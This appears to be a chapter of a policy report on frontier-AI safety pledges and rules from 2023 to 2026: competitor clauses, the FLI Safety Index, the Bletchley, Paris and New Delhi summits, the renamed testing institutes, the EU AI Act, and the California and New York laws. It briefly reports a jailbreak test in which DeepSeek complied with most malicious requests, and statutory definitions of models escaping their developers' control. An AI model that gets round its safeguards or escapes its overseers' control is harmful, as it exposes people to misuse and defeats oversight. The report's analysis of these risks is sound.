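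One reviewer for the institute objected that, under all the developers' frameworks, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". OpenAI has such a clause, and Anthropic now considers its competitors' conduct when deciding whether to pause. The Seoul text made no exception for competitors' conduct, so a company that uses such a clause to release a model above its threshold may follow its own framework and still break its Seoul commitment.

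Suppose a company finds that its new model is too dangerous and that its safeguards don't work well enough. Under the Seoul promise, it must hold the model back. A competitor clause lets it go ahead anyway if a rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. The next company can then point to both of them, so the general standard can fall even though each company follows its own framework. Stelling and colleagues give the same warning about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

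Such clauses have a reasonable justification. If a dangerous ability is already available to anyone who wants it, one company's restraint protects few people. The company also loses customers to a less careful rival, and perhaps loses influence over the industry's standards. But this argument is convincing only if the rival's model really is as capable, and the company making that comparison is the one that wants to release its own model.

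R1 made competitor clauses easier to use, because companies could now point to a capable rival that had no safety framework. This does not prove that R1 caused any company to add such a clause.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was soon accused of breaking the Seoul commitments in practice. On 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris deadline, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Google called the release experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April, when the public had been using the model for a month.

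In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google DeepMind, organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments by publishing its safety information late and saying too little about the role of outside testers. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models went through rigorous safety checks and that Britain's AI Security Institute was among the outside testers.

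The Seoul signatories promised "public transparency" but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so Google could report late without violating the wording of the commitments. Its reply about testing still did not answer the parliamentarians' complaint, which was about when and how Google told the public about its tests. A report published weeks after a model's release cannot help anyone decide beforehand whether the release is safe.

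Calling the model "experimental" is a weak defence, because its ability to help with a cyberattack does not depend on its label, and the public could already use it. Jen Gennai had offered a similar reason in 2023 for not letting her reviewers recommend against Bard. Google did not change the wording of its transparency promise, but it published the information too late to serve its main purpose.

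### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's Index of July 2026 is the fullest comparison of the companies since Seoul. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, risk assessment and current harms. The institute gathered the evidence from public documents and a questionnaire. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and gave every company a letter grade in each area. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

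| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Points | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
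| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

Companies scored worst on "existential safety", meaning their plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, helped by its more detailed framework, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The three companies that failed overall came from the United States, China and France, so the results do not divide neatly between Western and Chinese companies.

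The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Stuart Russell, had advised on the 2023 letter. Two of the 37 indicators measure whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire.

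These two indicators fall under information sharing, so they do not affect the grades for safety frameworks. But the institute's view that the dangers are extreme shapes what it measures and how severely it grades. The ranking of the companies is more informative than their letter grades. Stelling and colleagues used different criteria and also ranked Anthropic first.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-source developers. It argued that companies using its models can train them further and add the safety controls they need, and that it would be dangerous to let a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. This is a fair objection to some of the tests, because a model that its developer expects customers to adapt may do badly when examiners test it without the customers' controls.

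Releasing open weights does not explain why Mistral has no framework. Mistral signed the same text in Seoul as the other companies, and that text contains no exemption for open weights. Meta's framework covers open releases and the possibility that an attacker will retrain the model, which shows that a company can write rules for such models. Customers' controls also do not protect against someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, so the last safeguard against such misuse is the developer's decision whether to publish the weights.

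The institute's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. The summary attributes the judgement that this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board" to "reviewers", but the full report attributes it to a single reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. Anyone can still check the finding itself by comparing the published versions of the frameworks.

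The companies have given up their commitment to act even if their competitors don't. Russell went further, saying on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The frameworks don't support quite so strong a claim. Google, for example, still requires someone to judge the remaining risk acceptable before a release.

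Shortly before the Index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause. All three would require well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify. A joint pause would reduce the danger more than one company's restraint could, but any major developer could prevent it by refusing, whereas each signatory could have kept the Seoul promise by itself.

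## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Paris and New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in England, on 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models might cause catastrophic harm, and resolved to work on the danger together. In February 2025, three weeks after the release of DeepSeek-R1, most of the same governments signed a statement in Paris that did not mention catastrophic harm. France had announced most of this shift away from safety by July 2024, before R1 was released or the new American government took office, so neither seems to have been the main cause.

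The Bletchley summit's main practical effects were the testing institutes that governments set up around it in Britain and the United States, and an international scientific report on AI risks. The institutes have since changed their names and some of their work.

### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia among the participants. Their governments singled out frontier models, which they wrote had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Someone might misuse such a model, or its developers might fail to make it do what they intended. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

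The governments assigned companies that develop unusually powerful models a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety, including testing them. They also encouraged companies to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous abilities. The governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop domestic policies suited to those risks, along with tools for safety testing. They promised to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier AI, including at future AI safety summits.

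None of this obliged a government to test a model or pass a law. The signatories qualified many of their promises with "as appropriate" and accepted that their approaches might differ. Besides catastrophe, they mentioned bias, privacy, public services and the gap between rich and poor countries, and they wanted regulation to be "pro-innovation". These subjects were already part of the summits before France put them first in Paris.

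On the second day, a smaller group discussed joint safety testing by governments and companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group as ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The United States and China had both acknowledged the danger in the declaration they signed the day before, but they did not agree to test for it together, as China was not in this group.

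### France's plans before R1

South Korea, which hosted the next summit in May 2024, dropped "safety" from the name and added innovation and inclusion to its aims. At the summit, companies made their pledge to publish safety frameworks, but only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. France, the next host, moved much further from the British approach.

Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, traced the French position to a March 2024 report by the government's AI commission, whose co-chair, Anne Bouverot, went on to organise the Paris summit. The commission largely dismissed extreme risks as hype and suggested that talk of them helped justify barriers against new competitors, to the benefit of dominant American companies. For example, it objected to an American rule requiring computing providers to report foreigners who trained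 powerful models, which it saw as an attempt to slow down other countries and spy on their industries. Pouget noted that the United States had also imposed reporting requirements on its own AI companies, which makes the accusation less convincing.

Bouverot explained the new name, the AI Action Summit, in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) on 19 July. She thought the word "safety" tended to focus attention on risks and kept people from "being on the front foot". After two summits, the organisers also wanted to show that they were "not just meeting to meet". Her main goal was what she called public interest AI, which meant helping countries without a large AI industry get computing power, data and practical training. She also wanted to discuss how AI would change jobs.

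Bouverot said that safety testing would continue through the network of national institutes, and that they should publish their results except on matters of national security. She opposed asking companies for "any further voluntary commitments" and preferred technical standards, with public reports on which companies met them. This was a reasonable answer to the weakness of voluntary pledges, but it was less persuasive because the Paris summit did not produce such standards.

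Within a week of the interview, Pouget wrote that France had "deprioritized" the risks of frontier models, and Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024) carried Bouverot's message in its headline. R1 and Trump's return to office were both still six months away, and Bouverot said in the interview that nobody knew how the American election would turn out.

The preparations that autumn followed the same plan. From September to November the organisers ran an online consultation, and *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) records 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and more than 121,000 votes. The question invited people to think about benefits, but the participants did not ask France to play down the concerns raised at Bletchley. One popular idea was to keep AI under human control and prevent "potential loss of control". Others were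 stronger legal rules and a global ethical framework, with regular reports like those on climate change.

Two days after R1 came out, the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) listed five themes: AI for public services, changes in jobs, innovation and culture, trust, and global AI governance. More than 800 people had been discussing them in contact groups since the previous summer. Neuillé (2025) observed in *From Safety To Action* that trust continued the discussions at Bletchley and Seoul but was "no longer the central pillar".

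R1 can't have caused the change of name, the choice of themes or the decision to seek no new safety pledges. It could still have affected the wording of the final statement, because negotiators had about two weeks between R1's release and the start of the EU's approval procedure on 5 February. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all member states had approved the text by the evening of 6 February. The version circulated the next day, in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had only "a minor update in the title". The American vice-president, JD Vance, spoke on 11 February, too late to shape the statement.

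The alarm over DeepSeek suited the French argument for openness in AI, which President Emmanuel Macron had already been promoting since at least 2018. Neuillé thought the alarm might increase interest in cheaper, open-source models and so help Mistral, France's leading AI company.

### Money and a speech in Paris

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025. Britain had limited its summit to 100 people from about 30 countries, whereas more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American research centre CSIS, points out that the larger attendance made agreement much harder but helped France attract investors.

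The evening before the summit opened, Macron announced on television that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France over the next few years. The money was private, according to Piquard in *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés*. Macron called it France's equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that Trump had presented the day after R1's release. The two sums are similar relative to population. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then put the European total at €200 billion. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it, and InvestAI, a new Commission programme, was to supply the other €50 billion.

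These were promises of future spending, and R1 was probably not the main reason for them. DeepSeek had seemed to show that a company could train an excellent model cheaply, which was, if anything, an argument for spending less. Macron's benchmark for France was American spending.

Vance used his first speech abroad as vice-president to reject the approach of the earlier summits. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", he said, and not about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". In the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four main points:

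- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner
- excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off
- AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool for authoritarian censorship
- AI should create jobs and make workers more productive without replacing them

Vance later said, in a line that newspapers repeated, that the "AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Nelson's *Three Fallacies* records him adding that it would be won by building, starting with reliable power plants. Vance also attacked the EU's rules on online content and personal data, and warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its companies. He left before von der Leyen spoke. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive'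 AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a "widening three-way rift" over the future of AI.

Vance argued that restrictions would "unfairly benefit incumbents", much as the French commission had argued a year earlier. Both governments thought fear of AI could protect established companies from competition, but Vance wanted to preserve the American lead in AI that France wanted to weaken. They could both give safety a smaller place at the summit without agreeing on what should replace it.

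### The Paris statement

The official text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS gives 61, and the first list that Macron's office gave the press, in its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), included Estonia twice and left out Cambodia. China, India and Japan all signed. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 signed again, but Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United States did not.

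The two texts differ most on severe risks and testing:

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | No mention; the only "risks" named are those to "information integrity" |
| Safety testing | Developers should test; governments will develop tools for testing | No mention |
| Duties of developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for powerful systems, and openness about plans to limit dangers | Nothing new; governments "note the voluntary commitments" of earlier summits |
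| Shared work by governments | Study frontier risks together and develop policies for them | A platform for public interest AI, observatories on jobs, and study of AI's energy use |
| Access and growth | Help for developing countries; regulation that favours innovation | The main subject, with open models, jobs, sustainability and the avoidance of market concentration |
| Legal force | None | None |

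The United States and Britain objected to the statement for different reasons. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on international institutions and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security". A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer also said that signing was not in Britain's interest, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*.

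Britain's explanation is believable, since the Paris statement doesn't mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, two of Britain's main concerns in 2023, and a footnote restricts it to civil uses of AI. But according to the same footnote, the previous summits also took this approach, and Britain had signed their declarations. Britain also had a reason to avoid a public disagreement with the new American government, so national security may not have been its only motive.

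### Whether Paris abandoned safety or widened the agenda

The Paris summit dismayed many people who had welcomed the one at Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was vague and unambitious, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Frontier models had become much more capable since 2023, so critics thought governments needed to do more about severe risks. A summit was also one of the few places where the United States and China discussed those risks, while other organisations could deal with jobs and investment.

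Supporters of the French approach thought that Bletchley had been too narrow. Pouget noted that many countries worried most about missing AI's benefits, and they had little part in discussions about models that only a few companies could build. Bouverot asked what red-teaming and frontier models meant to ordinary citizens, compared with detecting cancer or improving education. Creative Commons' *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* (2025) welcomed the launch of Current AI, a coalition for public-interest technology started by foundations, governments and investors, and of ROOST, a project to develop open tools for online safety.

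The Paris summit widened the agenda. It was the first in the series to discuss AI's energy use, and nine countries, including Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and India, became founding members of the platform for public interest AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found a consensus that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI, though with no guarantee that they would succeed. It also reported concern about a push for deregulation.

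The Paris statement could have added new subjects and still repeated a sentence on catastrophic risks from the Bletchley declaration, a short text that also covered the needs of developing countries. France also did not replace the old promises with firmer ones on present harms. CSIS found few concrete actions in the Paris statement and no substantial commitments on the environment. Some European officials were so unimpressed that they considered asking for an end to the summits.

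The signatories in Paris called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and praised the previous two summits for advancing cooperation on safety, so CSIS exaggerates slightly when it suggests that the concept of AI safety disappeared from the official documents. Experts also discussed the loss of human control at events around the main summit. But the governments set themselves no new task on severe risks. Although no government withdrew the Bletchley promise to intensify cooperation on frontier AI, they did little at the summit to carry it out.

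### The British and American testing institutes

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and the United States set up its own within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither could force a company to hand over a model, so both relied on companies to give them access, which they used to look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had originally asked it to study everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. It would now concentrate on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

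The institute's new mission kept the severe risks that the Paris statement left out, although its new name looks like part of the retreat from safety. Britain dropped some of the social questions that France had emphasised. The institute also continued to work on the problem of control, and in July 2025 it launched an international fund for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The change was therefore a smaller loss for people who mainly feared catastrophe than for those more worried about discrimination.

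The American institute's purpose changed more. According to Neuillé, the Biden administration had asked it to mitigate "the risks of advanced AI systems" so that the country could benefit from the technology. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and would oppose foreign regulation it considered burdensome to American companies.

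The old and new tasks compare as follows:

| Institute | Original mission | Mission after the change of name |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Test advanced models and study risks ranging from bias to loss of control | Test advanced models and study serious security risks, including criminal misuse |
| United States | Reduce the risks of advanced AI through research, testing and guidance | Test for national security risks, assess foreign models, and support American innovation and standards |

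Lutnick kept the tests of whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. He also told the centre to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, where the effect of R1 is easier to see. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model, an updated R1, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

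The difference is large and useful to know for anyone choosing a model. But the centre was supposed to promote American AI as well as judge it, so it had a stake in the comparison. A test by an institute in a third country would have been more persuasive.

In 2026 both institutes still depend on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models. The British institute tests whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology and chemistry, tries to defeat their safeguards, and looks for behaviour that could make the models hard to control. The American centre's tests focus on national security and comparisons with foreign models. The White House keeps its August 2026 framework for government reviews confidential, so the public cannot use it to judge how demanding the reviews are.

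Other countries set up safety institutes even as the summits moved away from safety. Japan, South Korea and Canada announced theirs around the Seoul summit, and France created one, INESIA, a week before the Paris summit. China presented a counterpart in Paris, though CSIS notes that it works somewhat differently from the British and American institutes.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley promised to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of AI risks, and they kept that promise more fully than most of the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) appeared shortly before the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, led the work, and over a hundred experts took part. The report's advisory panel included representatives from Rwanda, the Philippines, Switzerland and Ukraine as well as the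 main AI powers.

The experts reviewed the evidence on deliberate misuse, on malfunctions such as bias and loss of control, and on wider effects such as lost jobs and environmental damage. The report therefore covered the concerns of both Bletchley and Paris, and the French organisers could have used it to connect them. Bengio discussed it at many side events, but the governments did not mention it in their Paris statement and referred instead to a scientific panel planned by the United Nations.

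A second edition came out in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. The report has probably survived partly because it assesses evidence without recommending policies, so a government can support it and still refuse to regulate. It gives officials in countries without a testing institute a common account of the risks, but governments don't have to act on it.

### The New Delhi Declaration

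India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. The declaration came out late on 21 February, a day later than expected. This time both the United States and Britain endorsed it, as did China and the EU. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) listed the total as 88 countries and international organisations. Others then joined, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government information site Vikaspedia, later put the total at 91.

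The signatories declared that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". They grouped their aims under seven headings, which they called chakras. Safety comes under "secure and trusted" AI, and the other six cover wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, training and energy-efficient systems. The Bletchley participants, by contrast, met mainly because of the risks of frontier models.

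The principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. That may explain why the United States accepted them a year after refusing to sign in Paris. The signatories also stressed respect for national sovereignty, which suits an American government that distrusts international rules. Because the United States signed, Britain no longer had to choose between its closest ally and the other signatories.

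Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, said the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration Signed by US, Russia, China*. Many participants in the New Delhi summit had hoped that middle powers would gain more say over a technology dominated by American and Chinese companies. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that some of them left with mixed feelings because the week had brought large investments but few binding commitments.

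## Government rules in the United States and Europe

No government could fine a company for ignoring the safety pledges companies made in 2023 and 2024. Binding rules are harder to ignore, but how long they lasted depended on who had the power to cancel them. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The European Union kept its requirements for developers of large models but postponed other parts of its AI Act. Eight months after the release of DeepSeek-R1, California enacted a law requiring safety frameworks.

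### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects from civil rights to immigration, but its firmest requirements applied to companies that trained very large models. For these, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

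An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and in practice a training run uses perhaps 40% of that capacity. At that rate, a company would need about 32,000 chips running for three months to reach the order's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The threshold is nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of the calculations used to train GPT-4, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

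Grok-3, the first model above the threshold, came out a month after the repeal. But the reporting duty began at the planning stage, so some companies probably had to report models they had not yet released. The Commerce Department proposed permanent quarterly reporting in September 2024 but had not completed the rule when Biden left office.

The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model. A company that discovered a dangerous ability had to inform the government but could then legally sell the model. The reports went to officials, not the public, so outsiders would have learned little directly from the order even if it had survived.

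Trump repealed Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, as his party had promised. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. It directed officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing regulations and building data centres faster. It also recommended testing frontier models for national security risks. The renamed American testing institute does this testing with companies' consent.

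No mandatory rule replaced the duty to report, since the August 2026 framework for government reviews and the White House Accord are both voluntary. The United States therefore had a federal reporting requirement for less than 15 months, when hardly any model was large enough to fall under it.

### What the EU kept, delayed and dropped

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements were due to take effect in stages over three years. One of its two most relevant sets of rules covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, assessing credit or helping the police. The other covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added the second set during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had shown how many uses a single model could have.

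Since 2 August 2025, the European Union has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must also reduce the risks, secure the model, report serious incidents and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

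The European threshold for training compute is a tenth of Biden's. Training GPT-4 used about twice the European limit, while training R1's base model used only about a third of it. DeepSeek could therefore train a model that rivalled OpenAI's best without automatically taking on the stricter duties. The Commission can still impose those duties on a model below the threshold by designating it a systemic risk if its abilities justify doing so.

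The Commission published a code of practice for these duties on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies must obey the law whether or not they sign, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply. Other companies have to convince the Commission by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

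Under the safety chapter, much of what companies promised in Seoul becomes a way to meet a legal duty. Signatories with the largest models must write a safety framework, set levels of risk they will not accept, and give the framework to the Commission's AI Office. They only have to publish a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks. As a result, companies may disclose more to regulators than the Seoul commitments required, but less to the public.

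In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. They argued that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and that Europe could not compete in AI while its companies were working out what the law meant. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect a month later.

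For the high-risk rules, the Commission changed its mind within five months. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its main reason for delaying the high-risk duties was practical. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and a company that had to guess might spend heavily on the wrong system. The Commission first wanted to link the start to the completion of the standards, with a final deadline. The Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates, and their negotiators agreed on them in May 2026:

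| Duty | Original start | Start agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
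| Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delays are considerable for the people the high-risk rules are meant to protect. For example, a job applicant whom an automated system rejects in early 2027 will not have the safeguards that were originally due under the Act by then. But the duties remain in the law with a set date, and the timetable for the frontier-model rules did not change.

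The amendments delayed the rules much more than they weakened them. The Commission tried to remove some duties, including the requirement that companies register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. The negotiators restored that requirement, because a public register lets outsiders question the companies' judgement. They also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

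Europe's clearest cut was the proposed AI Liability Directive, which was separate from the AI Act. The Commission had proposed it in 2022 to help people sue when AI harmed them. A rejected job applicant who suspects that an AI system discriminated against them usually can't see how the system worked, and so can't prove that a company's mistake led to the rejection. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the applicant showed that the company had breached a duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the system's decision, unless the company proved otherwise.

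The European Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the file, objected that this would leave victims facing a legal "Wild West". A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers some of the same harms. It treats software as a product and makes it easier to claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data, but it doesn't cover discrimination.

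The Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive three weeks after R1's release, on the day JD Vance spoke against European regulation in Paris, so the decision looked like a concession. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that American pressure was behind the wider effort to simplify the rules. Earlier events support her denial to some extent. The directive had been stuck since 2022, and Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had called for lighter digital rules in September 2024. R1 and Vance's speech may have made the withdrawal easier to defend, but the campaign for it began before both. The directive had never become law, so withdrawing it did not repeal any existing rule.

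### California's two bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. The bill required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It also forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

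Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi had opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, and after it was amended, Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them. He argued that a small model in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous than a large one that answers customers' questions, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

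R1 appeared less than four months later and strengthened part of his argument. DeepSeek had trained its base model with about 3% of the computation needed for SB 1047 to apply. But the bill's supporters could answer that the largest models are still the most likely to have new and poorly understood abilities, and that a law that misses some dangerous models can still be useful for the rest.

Newsom then asked a group of experts, among them the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice on what to do instead. They recommended concentrating on transparency, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, largely along those lines. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The three texts compare as follows:

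| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it, publish a redacted copy | Write it, publish it, follow it | Write it and publish it |
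| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

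SB 53 is much less ambitious than SB 1047, as their maximum fines show. For a model whose training used $500 million of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation that caused harm and $150 million for a second. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all its duties. The maximum under the EU's Act is 3% of revenue or more. A company might well pay SB 53's fine to avoid delaying an important product, although it would also have to explain to customers and investors why it broke the law.

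Unlike the Seoul commitments, SB 53 legally binds large developers to their own safety frameworks. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must then follow it, and the attorney general can sue if they don't. A company that promises four weeks of testing in its framework but allows only five days has therefore broken the law. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers, which helps expose lapses that outsiders would otherwise never hear about.

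California's SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their safety frameworks, but companies still write the frameworks themselves. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, without setting a minimum standard for any of them. A company can legally weaken its rules if it does so openly and gives its reasons. It can also include a competitor clause and use it. The law may even encourage vaguer promises, because breaking a promise such as "we will stop development" could now lead to a lawsuit as well as embarrassment.

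### New York, Illinois and the first lawsuit

The RAISE Act also became much weaker before it was signed into law. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated changes with legislators that made the bill similar to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Companies still have less time to report incidents in New York than in California.

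Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of a catastrophic risk, which uses the same figures as California's, 50 people and $1 billion. The risk can come from a model that gives expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Reports of critical incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. A company may be franker with officials if rivals and journalists won't read its report, but the public will depend on those officials to notice any pattern in the reports.

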